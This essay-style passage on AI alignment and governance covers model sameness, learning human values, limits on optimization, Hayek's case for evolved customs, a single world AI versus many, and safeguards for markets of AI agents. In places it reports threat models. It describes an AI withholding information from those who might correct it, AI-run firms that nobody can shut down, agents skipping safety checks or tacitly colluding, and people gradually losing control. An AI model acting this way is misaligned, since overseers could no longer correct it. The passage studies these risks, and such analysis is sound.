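People also worry that models give everyone much the same answers, even to questions that have many good ones. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests from real users. They scored the similarity between answers on a scale from near 0 for unrelated texts to near 1 for near-copies. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

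Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers exaggerate the problem. The original study used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

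In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also think of rivers, so it is still unclear whether models are unusually repetitive.

Repetitive metaphors reveal little about values, but Jiang and colleagues also report a more relevant result. They had 25 people rate each answer and found that the models developers use to score answers in training matched these ratings less well when people's tastes differed. A developer who trains a model on such scores may teach it a single standard of quality that many people do not share.

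But Zhang and colleagues found clear differences between companies' models when values conflicted. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Google's Gemini emphasised emotional depth more, and models from OpenAI and xAI favoured efficiency. So AI models do not seem to share one set of values. A city that used one company's model for every decision would still get that company's priorities throughout.

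### Learning, asking and holding back

A defender of the single AI can reply that nobody has to write people's values down, because an AI can learn them. The box-carrying robot had no information about vases, but a language model learns about them from text, along with far more goods than any committee could list. Its designers are therefore less likely to leave a good out altogether. This makes the theorem about unlisted goods matter much less in practice, as long as training gets the model to act on what it has learned.

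*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI cannot reliably learn people's values from their choices, because choices also reflect addiction, fashion and pressure from others. A woman who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her family. Researchers can try to filter out distorted choices, but they cannot work out what counts as distortion from the choices alone.

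Edelman and colleagues also think that values written as plain text are too vague to apply reliably in new situations. They want "thick" models of value, which would record why someone values something and how it connects to her other values. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about her health wants energy and joy more than the longest possible life. They acknowledge the approach is still mostly theoretical.

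*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The search began with four influential papers on training models, largely from human feedback, so the sample probably leans towards work on preferences.

An AI that knew its understanding of values was incomplete could ask before it acted. Suppose it is considering whether to cancel the carers' tea. Cancelling would save time worth 2 units if the tea does not matter, but do 8 units of harm if it does. If the AI sees a 30% chance that the tea matters, cancelling without asking would lose 1 unit on average (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8). Asking first and cancelling only if nobody minds would gain 1.4 units on average (0.7 × 2), so the AI should ask unless the burden of asking is greater than that gain.

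An AI that is 99% sure the tea does not matter gains only 0.08 by asking, so it will usually not ask. If it has never considered that the tea might matter, it will not ask at all, which is Kirzner's problem of unsuspected gaps applied to values. The answers may also conflict, since some residents want the tea and others want the carer to finish sooner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expects people to rewrite its objective may also have a reason to withhold information from them.

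The remaining defence is to optimize less hard. In the example of the 12 units, an AI that stopped when its score reached 4 would have given the residents the best possible result, but it could not have told from its score that it should stop there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites at least a decade of research on ways to limit optimization. In a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the AI starts from a pool of plans that it has some reason to trust, such as those that human schedulers would draw up. It ranks them by its score and picks one at random from the top tenth.

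This makes any given plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the pool. If one schedule in 100 leaves no time for tea, the AI will choose such a schedule at most one time in ten, even if nobody has told it why tea matters. But if one plan in 10,000 would be catastrophic, the AI could choose such a plan as often as one time in 1,000, and at that rate it would more likely than not choose one over 1,000 separate decisions. The AI also gives up most of the advantage of being cleverer than the schedulers, since it can only choose among plans they might have made. Its protection for things nobody listed comes from the schedulers' habits and is only as good as those habits.

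## Do evolved institutions hold knowledge worth keeping?

The schedulers' habits might be better than any reason the schedulers could give for them. Hayek built a second argument against planning on this possibility in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973 to 1979) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). This argument concerns rules of conduct that work for reasons nobody knows, whereas his argument about tin concerned knowledge that somebody has, such as a mine owner who knows that his mine has flooded. If Hayek is right, an AI could question and observe every living person and still miss part of what a custom does.

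### How a useful rule can spread without anyone understanding it

Suppose most villages in a region cheat strangers. One village starts to keep its promises to them, perhaps because a preacher says that a god is watching (variation). Traders prefer to deal there, so the village grows richer, and some of its neighbours copy its habits without knowing which of them made it rich (imitation). Villages that keep promises grow and attract settlers, while the others shrink (selection). Parents teach their children that decent people keep promises (transmission). After a few centuries, the whole region follows the rule. The rule contains knowledge in the sense that people who follow it act as if they understood that it makes long-distance trade possible, though perhaps nobody ever has.

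Hayek thought that many such rules went against instinct. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he wrote that people's innate rules suited bands of 15 to 40 hunters and gatherers, and that larger societies had to repress some of them. On this view, a rule can be useful even if it feels wrong to nearly everyone.

*Hayek and the Forces of History*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, summarises the book's boldest claim, that people can neither understand these norms rationally nor construct a substitute for them. A weaker claim is that some customs contain useful knowledge that nobody who follows them can state. This claim has much better evidence, and it is enough to make it hard for an AI to improve on custom.

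### Two days of waiting

The best-known example comes from Joseph Henrich, who studies the evolution of culture. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of his account. Bitter varieties of cassava, a starchy root, can release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and let the fibre and starch sit for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

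Boiling cassava removes its bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but boiling alone does not prevent slow poisoning, which can damage the nerves and thyroid over years. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the traditional procedure is meant only to remove the bitterness. She drops the steps that seem unnecessary and has more time for her children. Years later her family falls ill, and nothing obvious connects the illness to her cooking.

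Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that people follow the last steps on faith. They asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on, whether the two-day wait changes the taste. She replied that the dough ferments during the wait, and that people prefer the resulting sourdough flavour and breadlike texture. The wait also takes little effort, while the laborious earlier steps have obvious benefits. Mercier and Morin admit that people may like the flavour only because they grew up with it.

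Their reply weakens the claim that people copy customs blindly, but it doesn't make the AI's task easier. If an AI asked why the dough stands for two days, it would get an honest answer about taste and might suggest a quicker recipe with sourdough flavouring. However, an AI with a chemistry laboratory wouldn't have to rely on that answer. Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide and found that it fell at each stage. So science can recover the knowledge in this custom once somebody thinks to measure the right thing.

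People who understand a custom may be able to improve on it. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Henrich suggests that this worked because the cracks were roughly random, so caribou could not learn which places to avoid. He adds that hunters who knew this would probably drop the ritual or follow their own hunches. An AI could give them a random number generator, which would work at least as well if they followed its results.

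### Faster wheels

Old customs are poor evidence of how they arose, so Maxime Derex and colleagues tried to reproduce the process in a laboratory. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a rival team, describes their 2019 experiment. Students in Lille, working in chains of five, moved weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a one-metre track. Each student had five tries and could see the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Along the chain, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour to 146, close to the maximum of about 154. Each student then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The last students in the chains did no better than the first, with about four and a half right answers.

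The rival team, in Lyon, noticed that the test offered a third answer, "no difference", which was never correct. A student who guessed among three answers would get about 3.3 out of 10 right, compared with 5 if there were only two. When the team repeated the experiment without that answer, students' understanding did improve as the wheels improved.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the wheel experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. Scores on the comparison test rose only slightly. But the theories people wrote for their successors improved clearly over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

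The three experiments are good evidence that people can improve a design without fully understanding it, but they don't show that understanding contributes nothing. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, still thinks the evidence favours culture over individual reasoning, while Morin objects that the students understood enough to avoid plainly bad settings.

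Boyd also worked with Jacob Harris and Brian Wood on a field study of 64 skilled Hadza bow makers in Tanzania (*Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, ASU News, 2021). Harris and Wood asked the bow makers how small changes to a bow would affect its noise or the arrow's speed. The bow makers understood only part of how their bows work, and older men understood no more than younger ones. Some design choices seemed to follow social norms rather than performance, so a tradition that produces excellent bows may also preserve features that don't make them work better.

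A student testing a wheel sees a time after every try, and a hunter sees whether his arrow hits. A village that changes its marriage rules gets no such quick feedback, so these studies give Hayek less support on the rules he cared about most.

### Rules with no apparent use

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI that inferred the purpose of an arrow would leave out most of this work. But the Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows differently, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

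Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone. They argue that such rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the important ones. If 60% of a woman's neighbours would punish a rule-breaker, and she estimates this share from the incidents she sees, her estimate will typically be off by about 22 percentage points after five incidents and about 7 after 50. If nine in ten incidents concern silly rules, she sees 50 in the time it would take to see five if there were only important rules.

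When members of simulated groups of 100 lost little by signaling a willingness to punish, silly rules helped the groups survive a false alarm about enforcement. The rules also led members to leave sooner when enforcement really had declined. But when signaling took away 0.02 per interaction, compared with a benefit of 1 from an enforced important rule, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

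In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained AI agents that collected 24 kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later and cut the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. They did better under a taboo that marked any agent that ate it and rewarded others for punishing that agent. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made them avoid the poison even more, though it raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of training. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) explains that the extra taboo gives agents more practice at enforcing rules.

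The researchers supplied these rules, so the simulations don't show that such rules would evolve, or that any actual custom works this way. But they suggest a mistake an AI could make gradually. If a city has 20 pointless customs and each removal looks harmless, the AI might remove all 20 before finding that people had also stopped enforcing the useful rules.

### What spreads and what is good

A rule can spread because it helps a group conquer its neighbours, even if it harms the people who live under it. Hayek conceded much of this. Regulation (2018) quotes a passage from *The Fatal Conceit* in which he saw "no reason to expect" that evolved practices would "produce happiness".

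Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine a related doubt about values that biological evolution shaped. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values, on the grounds that natural selection shaped them and does not track moral truth. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, and many target only some values, such as the desire for retribution.

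The same doubt applies to customs, but it affects facts and values differently. If a cassava recipe spreads because poisoned families do badly, its success is evidence about cassava, whereas the success of a rule about who must obey whom may show only that groups with the rule grew, not that the rule is just. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger for means than for aims. But an AI's designers can't escape the problem by ignoring tradition, because evolution and custom also shaped their own values and those of everyone whose wishes coherent extrapolated volition would extrapolate. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what an AI does.

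Harmful customs can also last a long time. In Cato Unbound's *The Light "Between the Lines" Is Doing All the Work*, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur recalls that D. H. Lawrence defended the flogging of a sailor as part of a naval order that outsiders could not understand. Sandefur thinks Hayek's reverence for tradition gives people no basis for objecting to such customs. Communities with different rules can compete only if their members are free to leave, and Sandefur argues that this right has to come from a principle outside the competition. According to Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, Carl Menger, who founded Hayek's own school of economics, wrote that common law had often harmed the common good and that legislation had often improved it.

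Sandefur also doubts that the distinction between evolved and designed rules can guide anyone. Depending on how widely one looks, a reformer who wants to end flogging in the navy is either a planner interfering with its order or part of the variation by which that order evolves. John Hasnas replied that an evolved order has no final decision maker. Bruce Caldwell thought that people can recognise the difference even if they struggle to define it. Hasnas's test is more useful for AI. An AI that suggests dropping the carers' tea and lets each team decide is adding a variation, but if it orders every team to stop, nobody can compare teams that dropped the tea with teams that kept it.

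Researchers disagree about how often competition between groups is strong enough to preserve a rule that benefits the group. Suppose each villager gives up 1 unit by following a rule, and everyone gains 3 if nearly all follow it. Those who follow it end up with 2, and a secret cheat gets 3. If people copy whoever does best, cheating spreads until everyone has 0. The rule survives only if honest villages replace others faster than cheating spreads within villages, or if neighbours make cheats lose more than 1. Punishment seems a more dependable explanation of why rules survive, but it can preserve a harmful rule just as well as a useful one.

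### How quickly mistakes come to light

A firm that misjudges its customers loses money, and the owner sees the loss in the accounts. The harm from a bad custom may not show up in any accounts, and luck can hide it for a very long time. Suppose a rule raises a village's annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, while harvests and wars randomly change each village's size by about 5% a year. If one village has the rule and another does not, the rule's effect takes about 5,000 years to match the typical difference caused by luck. With 100 independent villages of each kind, luck largely averages out and the time falls to about 50 years.

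Cultural selection needs many separate groups, and it needs conditions to stay stable long enough for it to work. Robin Hanson has argued that the modern world lacks both. Thousands of peasant cultures once faced famine, disease and war, which eliminated many bad norms along with the people who held them. Now most people share a few large cultures, selection is weak, and norms change quickly. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and sees birth rates too low to replace the population as a sign of it.

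Low birth rates show that a norm may not last, but they don't show that it is bad for the people who choose smaller families. Hanson's more general point still seems right, and it limits the reach of Hayek's argument. A norm that many unconnected peoples kept for a thousand years deserves more trust than one that spread through a single global culture in the last fifty years.

Markets, science and common law correct mistakes faster than custom does, though each misses some kinds of mistake. This comparison of speed is a rough judgment.

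| Institution | What reveals a mistake | Time to correct it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | The owner loses money | Weeks to years | Harm to outsiders, and the wants of people who can't pay |
| Science | A prediction or a repeated experiment fails | Months to decades | Questions that nobody can test |
| Common law | Someone appeals, or a later judge rejects the rule | Years to decades | Harm to people who can't afford to sue |
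| Custom | People leave, copy others or fare badly | Decades to centuries | Slow harm, and harm to people who can't leave |

Science is probably the most accurate about facts, followed by markets, common law and custom. In the wheel experiment, which shows how science can work at its best, the Lyon team noticed a possible flaw within weeks of publication and had new data less than a year later. Markets accurately show whether customers will pay enough to cover a product's cost, but a truck firm can profit for decades from fumes that harm other people. A judge sees one dispute in great detail, but the two sides may be unusual, and the court hears little from people outside the case.

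None of the four is a good guide to values. Prices give more weight to the wishes of the rich, experiments can't show how much anyone's wishes should count, and court rulings depend on what judges think is fair. A custom may have lasted because people valued it, or because those it harmed had no way to resist.

### Can an AI read this knowledge from the record?

The biologists Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman compared 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world, the University of Notre Dame reports. The most common spices were the most effective against bacteria, and people in hot climates used more of them, though cooks did not need to know that spices fight bacteria. An AI could compare far more customs than any researcher has, and look for similar patterns in thousands of them, from crop rotation to funeral meals.

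A custom that works removes much of the evidence that it works. Henrich points out that Tukanoan children would rarely have seen anyone with cyanide poisoning, because processing the cassava prevents it. Medical records would have the same gap. An AI would have to find people who had stopped following the custom. A reader of Mercier and Morin quotes one such case from the physician Hans Rosling, who traced an outbreak of paralysis to cassava in 1981. After a terrible harvest the government was paying very high prices, so poor farmers sold all their processed cassava and came home so hungry that they ate raw roots. Such accidents are informative but rare. Neighbouring peoples also copy one another, so a hundred villages with the same custom may provide little more evidence than one.

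Texts can also mislead by being out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on old children's stories could perpetuate norms that people have since abandoned. An AI that learned from current behaviour would avoid this. *Reading the Room* (2026) sets up a test of learning from behaviour with 48 arbitrary norms, such as an unannounced rule that contributions to a debate must exceed 400 words. A model can't have read about these norms in training, so it has to infer them from how the community reacts. But a model that passed would know only what the community punishes, not what effects its rules have.

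### When is a rule safe to drop?

Rules are easiest to drop when their purpose is known and no longer applies. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats rules as stored results of the agreements people would reach if they bargained. An "emergency vehicles only" sign may lose its point once the emergency is over, and an AI could work out what people would now agree to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an AI whose constitution favours judgment over rules should in principle cope better with change. That is probably right where the AI can identify a rule's purpose. But an AI could misjudge the purpose, as Henrich's imaginary mother did when she thought it was to remove a bitter taste.

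John Stuart Mill called a tradition that people follow without knowing why "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Not knowing why is a good reason to investigate the tradition, but it doesn't make the tradition safe to abandon in the meantime. If nobody can explain it, the AI has to rely on trials and comparisons to judge it.

Suppose 300 residents go without the carers' tea for a year and none is seriously harmed by it. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1% a year. In a city with 5,000 housebound residents, that risk would harm 50 people a year. A one-year trial would also miss any harm that takes ten years to appear, as cassava poisoning can. To decide how long the trial should run, the AI would need a rough idea of how slowly the harms that the custom might prevent would appear, which is hard to estimate when nobody understands the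 custom.

The case for dropping the tea would be fairly strong if the AI could explain why the custom arose and lasted, and if places that gave it up long ago had done no worse. The AI should also check that carers still kept their other unwritten rules, and let some teams keep the custom so that the rest could go back to it. This might take a few years for the tea, but it could take a generation for rules about property or family life, and there may be few independent societies to compare.

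Keeping a rule during a long investigation can also do harm. People could see what flogging did to sailors without a complete theory of naval discipline. When a rule's harm is plain and its benefit is only a guess, it makes sense to first try going without the rule in a place that can restore it. The tea does no such harm, and the residents can tell the AI whether they would miss it.

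## Which arrangement fails less badly?

A city can learn what the carers' tea does by comparing teams that keep it with teams that drop it, as long as some teams are free to keep it and somebody can act on the result. A singleton could remove both conditions. But it could also prevent some disasters that a collection of independent AIs might not, so comparing the two arrangements requires considering both what can go wrong and how far the harm would spread.

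### The case for one authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton and uses it broadly. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) includes a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could overthrow. A singleton might contain many independent groups with their own aims, and might do little more than keep the peace among them. All singletons can solve global coordination problems.

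Arms races are one such problem. Suppose two countries could each spend a year testing a military AI before using it. Both would prefer a world in which both test, but neither wants to still be testing when the other has finished. So both may skip the tests, even though they understand the danger. A singleton could make both countries test first. Bostrom extends the argument to space, citing a model by Robin Hanson in which rival colonists burn up the resources they are racing to reach. Bostrom also thinks competition may favour traits that nobody would choose, and that a singleton could change which traits succeed.

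The case for a worldwide authority is strongest for technologies that a single actor could use to kill everyone, a danger Bostrom examined in later work. If one person in ten million would use such a technology, about 800 of the world's eight billion people would. Good laws in most countries are no protection if one country lets one of those people buy the equipment. Treaties can help, but only if every government is willing and able to enforce them. This is a good argument for giving a worldwide authority control over a few technologies, but not over local matters such as public transport.

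### When the one authority is wrong

Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that a bad one would have no neighbours. If a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and those who stay can see what works elsewhere. Another state may even invade. None of this could happen to a bad singleton, and better surveillance might allow it to last forever.

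The harm depends on how easily people can escape a mistake. Suppose any government has a 5% chance each decade of falling into grave error, and a country with healthy neighbours has a 50% chance each decade of getting out. In the long run, about 9% of countries would be in error. A singleton that could never get out would have a 40% chance of being in error after one century and a 92% chance after five centuries. But if its citizens could reform it as easily as those countries recover, it too would be in error only about 9% of the time. So the main argument against a singleton is the risk of lock-in. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it, which would preserve some of the comparisons that reformers need.

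A singleton would also be an unusually valuable target for capture, because whoever wrote its value specification would set the aims of the whole world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that a few private firms already write the rules of the systems citizens use to read, deliberate and decide, and that people inside them have "no exit and no voice". That seems exaggerated while several companies compete for users, but it could be literally true under a singleton run by one of them.

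Capture might also be easier to maintain than in the past. Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that democracies correct themselves through a free press, opposition parties and courts, while dictatorships suppress correction. Rulers used to have to pay many informants for total surveillance, but AI can do the same work for very little money.

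If one country or company tried to impose a singleton while others still had powerful weapons, the attempt could start the war it was supposed to prevent, even if the singleton's aims were excellent. Bostrom adds that trying to stop a singleton from forming can be dangerous too, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will form eventually.

### One system or twenty

A calculation shows why people who agree about the dangers of AI can disagree about singletons. Suppose any system that governs people has a 5% chance of grave error. If one system governs everyone, the chance that everything fails is 5%. If twenty systems each govern a twentieth of the population and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.05^20, or about 1 in 10^26, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

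With twenty systems, total failure is almost impossible if the harm from each failure stays where it starts, but about 13 times as likely as with one system if any single failure destroys everything.

Dividing the world does not reduce the average harm. On average, one system in twenty fails, so 5% of people live under a failed system, the same average as under a single ruler. But the other 95% can take in refugees, send help and show what a better system looks like.

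Most kinds of failure are neither purely local nor certain to spread. If each failure has a probability s of spreading to everyone, the chance of ruin with twenty systems is

1 − (1 − 0.05s)^20.

This equals the single ruler's 5% when s is about 5.1%. So twenty systems are less likely than a single ruler to end in ruin only if fewer than about one failure in twenty spreads to everyone. With fifty systems, the limit is about one in fifty. A bad bus timetable hardly ever harms anyone outside the city, so it falls well within these limits, but an AI that helps people design diseases probably exceeds them.

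The calculation also assumed that the systems fail independently, which is unlikely if they share a base model. Suppose that model has a 4% chance of a flaw that makes every system built on it fail, and local mistakes raise each system's total chance of failure to 5%.

| Arrangement | Chance that every system fails | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 5% | 5% |
| Twenty independent systems | About 1 in 10^26 | 64% |
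| Twenty systems on one base model | 4% | 22% |
| Twenty systems on four base models, five on each | About 1 in 400,000 | 31% |

Twenty systems built on the same base model are almost as likely to all fail at once as one system is to fail. Sharing a model does make it less likely that any of them fails, because their errors tend to happen together. If any single failure were fatal, people would be better off with one well-tested model than with many different ones.

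Moving from one base model to four makes total failure far less likely. The last row assumes that the four developers make independent mistakes, but they train on much of the same text. Zhang and colleagues did find that models from different companies weigh values differently, so the companies' mistakes about values may overlap only partly.

Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains that when agents built alike fail in the same way, the failure can look like agreement. Suppose three agents check a plan for moving housebound residents and all overlook the same danger. The supervisor sees three confident approvals and has less reason to look again than if only one agent had approved the plan.

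The chance of error also may not be 5% in both arrangements. Competitors in a hurry might test their systems less, which would raise it for each system. The builders of a singleton might have more time, but their specification would have to suit every place on Earth, while a local system's would only have to suit one.

### Harm that no single AI intends

The calculation counts systems that fail, but many AIs might also do great harm together while each does roughly what its owner asked. Critch (2021) tells several such stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

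In the main scenario, companies start using software that recommends more profitable decisions. It works so well that it replaces managers, and firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They also sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can persuade a court they do any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, everyone depends on the companies and nobody can shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

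Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate to keep up and governments demand more detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and the other countries relax theirs or fall behind. The story ends the same way each time because competition removes whoever is slower. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step, so fixing one company's AI would do little to change the outcome. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person stops to look in a window, the rest walk on and the straggler catches up.

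He makes a similar point about war. Two countries build systems to detect attacks, and each promises to retaliate with everything it has. One detector malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether the system retaliates automatically or an officer acts on its report. Better detectors would reduce the risk, but so would an arrangement in which neither country relied on such threats.

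One reviewer of the post thought Critch overestimated how quickly an economy adopts whatever is most efficient, since big firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may object. Another thought AIs with bad aims of their own were the larger danger, and that the post distracted from it. Other readers asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully would keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of water. A faithful AI manager would surely warn the board, and the managers of rival companies would have the same reason to seek a deal.

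These readers also pointed out that looking after people need not be expensive. Suppose one company grows by 10% a year, and its rival grows by 9.9% because it spends a hundredth of its investment on people's needs. After 50 years the rival is only about 4% smaller. But keeping people in charge could slow growth far more than looking after them. If waiting for the board's approval reduced a company's growth from 10% to 5%, it would be a tenth of the size of its competitor over the same 50 years. Even if every board wanted all companies to slow down, each might still tell its own AI not to wait for approval.

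Critch's story is therefore more convincing about how people could lose control than about how they would run out of oxygen. The remedy would be for competitors to agree to keep some decisions slow enough for people to make. A singleton could impose that limit, but without one, governments would have to agree on it and resist relaxing it to attract business.

### When institutions no longer need people

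People might accept some loss of control if they could rely on companies and governments to keep serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people cannot rely on this, because institutions serve them partly out of need for their work, taxes and cooperation. Voters and consumers also steer institutions deliberately, but nobody has ever seen how institutions would behave without that need.

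In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of it. Companies pay people because they need the work, and people spend the money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police, who may refuse an order to shoot.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from people's work. A year-long general strike would cost it 80, so it has good reason to accept a reform that costs 20. If AI companies later provide 95 of the 100 units, the same strike costs at most 5, and the government can ignore the strikers even though their votes and grievances haven't changed.

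Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of *rentier states*, which rely largely on income from sources such as oil. They depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that protections can survive if people establish them while they still have bargaining power.

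Culture might change in a similar way. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the damage that beliefs can do. AIs could keep spreading such a belief no matter how badly its human followers fared. This would weaken the selection that, according to Hayek, gave customs their value.

Having many institutions does not solve this problem, because a thousand companies that need no workers have no more reason to look after them than one company has. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions would keep each other in check. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would replace people's lost wages, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

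A singleton would have the same problem. If it never needed anyone's work or consent, the way it treated people would depend entirely on its value specification. So the argument doesn't favor a singleton over many AIs, except that a singleton with good aims could stop competitors from pushing people out. The argument does weaken a common reason for trusting decentralization, namely that markets and democracies have served people fairly well so far.

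The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI could do office work but not police a street or lift a patient, institutions would still need many people. Partial automation might also raise wages for a while, but in a path that Kulveit and colleagues sketch from earlier simulations, wages then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not show that people were safe.

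Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many important decisions AI makes and how much of the economy's output it produces, and limiting the influence that AI systems accumulate. They admit that nobody yet has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process.

### Local power

Who keeps some bargaining power may depend on which work AI replaces last. The economist Roger Myerson, who helped prove the limits on bargaining between a buyer and a seller with private values, divides workers into two groups in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Networkers" could do their jobs from home during the covid-19 pandemic, while "caretakers" had to be somewhere in person. Networkers take in digital information and send out more of it, which AI can learn to do with enough examples.

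In Myerson's account, motors replaced muscle and fast communication made educated people more useful to large organisations. The growth of a literate middle class may then have helped democracy spread. AI could have nearly the opposite effect, pushing people back towards looking after local things while fewer people direct larger organisations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect bigger firms, but Myerson's concern is that concentrated power could undermine political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations.

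In the city, the networkers include the planners who schedule buses and care visits, and the caretakers include carers and mechanics. If AI replaces the planners, whoever owns the AI still needs the carers to come to work. Carers who answer to a local council could refuse to carry out a cruel policy, at least until robots can do their work. Myerson would also tax AI to subsidise education, because employers who can buy artificial intelligence may stop paying for human intelligence. He calls predictions about AI's social effects, including his own, informed speculation.

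Local people also have some power over AI companies because data centres need land and electricity. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, according to an opinion article in The Korea Times (2026). The article calls local permission one of the last forms of leverage that citizens have over an industry whose systems they can't inspect, but adds that a determined government could override them by taking the land, overruling local planning or using emergency powers over the grid. Local consent therefore protects people only if the law makes it hard to bypass. As data centres become more valuable, companies have more reason to seek changes to that law.

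### Safeguards for a market of agents

Rules could also govern how AIs deal with each other. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AI able to do anything people can do may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might assign the work, a second find the company's filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. The group can do what no single agent can, so a regulator who tests each agent separately may miss what they can do together.

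They mainly propose having such agents trade inside a controlled market. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would let investigators trace harm to its source. Agents that clogged a shared database with useless text would pay a fee, like the one for truck fumes in Krier's scheme. If trading suddenly sped up or one group seized most of the computing power, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market. A related paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may first need testing in a market sealed off from the real economy.

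Agents that take on dangerous tasks would also leave a deposit and lose it if an independent overseer found them careless. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by skipping a safety check, and the overseer catches one case in five. The deposit must exceed 500 for skipping the check to lose money on average. Few owners could afford a deposit that matched possible harm in the billions, so deposits work best against moderate harms.

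Tomašev and colleagues think a market like this could be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can watch transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret one system's internal reasoning. That is an advantage when the agents deal openly. But they also note that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, and that agents could make more decisions than human reviewers could check.

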